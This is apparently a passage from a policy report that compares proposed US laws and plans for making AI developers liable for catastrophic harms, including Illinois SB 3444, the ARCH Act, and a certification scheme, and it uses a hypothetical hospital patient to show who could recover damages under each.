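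An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit AI companies' liability for "critical harms" if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Its thresholds, which include 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage, are close to those of the ARCH Act. A disaster that made a developer strictly liable under the ARCH Act could leave the victims with no claim under SB 3444. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill in April 2026, and Anthropic opposed it, according to ChatAI's *AI Giants Battle Over Illinois Bill That Shields Companies From Liability* (2026).

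Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, object that nobody yet knows which precautions work, and that a protected company would have little reason to take any that the certificate did not require. They also point out that a company can already use good practices as evidence of reasonable care, and that insurers have nothing to price if their customers cannot be liable. Ball replies that governments would oversee the certifiers, several of which could try different approaches. Competition between certifiers could improve their standards, but developers might also choose the most lenient one, so the plan depends heavily on the government's willingness to withdraw a bad certifier's authority.

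A shield would largely remove the fear that written standards create liability. It would also make those standards much harder to challenge. If all six companies held certificates based on the same inadequate test, a victim could no longer argue that the whole industry had been careless.

### Who would recover, and what legislatures have enacted

These proposals would spare victims from proving joint control but would do little for someone who cannot identify the model. The last column of the table covers the hospital patient from the earlier examples, who has $12 million in damages and knows only that a criminal used a model from one of six companies.

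| Proposal | What the victim must prove | Who pays | The hospital patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | One company's liability under ordinary law, and catastrophic damages beyond its means | That company, then all the others by risk score | Recovers nothing, because she cannot establish the first company's liability |
| ARCH Act | A frontier model caused catastrophic harm, and the defendant was in its chain of development | Any frontier developer in the chain, for the whole | Recovers nothing, because the model is unknown and the harm is probably too small |
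| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | A defective frontier model, and conduct by the defendant that was a proximate cause | Any liable developer, distributor or deployer, for the whole | Recovers nothing unless she identifies the model |
| Ball's certification plan | Against a certified company, no proof is enough if a customer misused the model | The victim, unless the criminal or an uncertified company can pay | Recovers nothing from certified companies |

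No legislature appears to have enacted any of the four, or the Illinois bill, by early December 2026. Congress has concentrated on audits and transparency. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill to require both from large frontier developers, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Their earlier, broader draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to ArcaMax. Developers would probably have used that clause to challenge a state version of the ARCH Act, which declares development itself abnormally dangerous. Georgia's ban on industry-wide theories against manufacturers, which protects defendants, remains a rare example of a statute directly on the subject.

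Congress has, however, made another industry pay collectively, regardless of whose product caused an injury. Under a 1986 statute, a tax on each dose of covered vaccines finances a compensation fund. A person with a recognised injury does not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, and generally has to apply to the fund before suing. A similar fund for AI could pay the hospital patient once she showed that an AI model had probably written the malicious software. Careful and careless developers would pay at the same rate unless the tax reflected their safety records, and Congress would have to decide how to tax open-weight models that people download for free.
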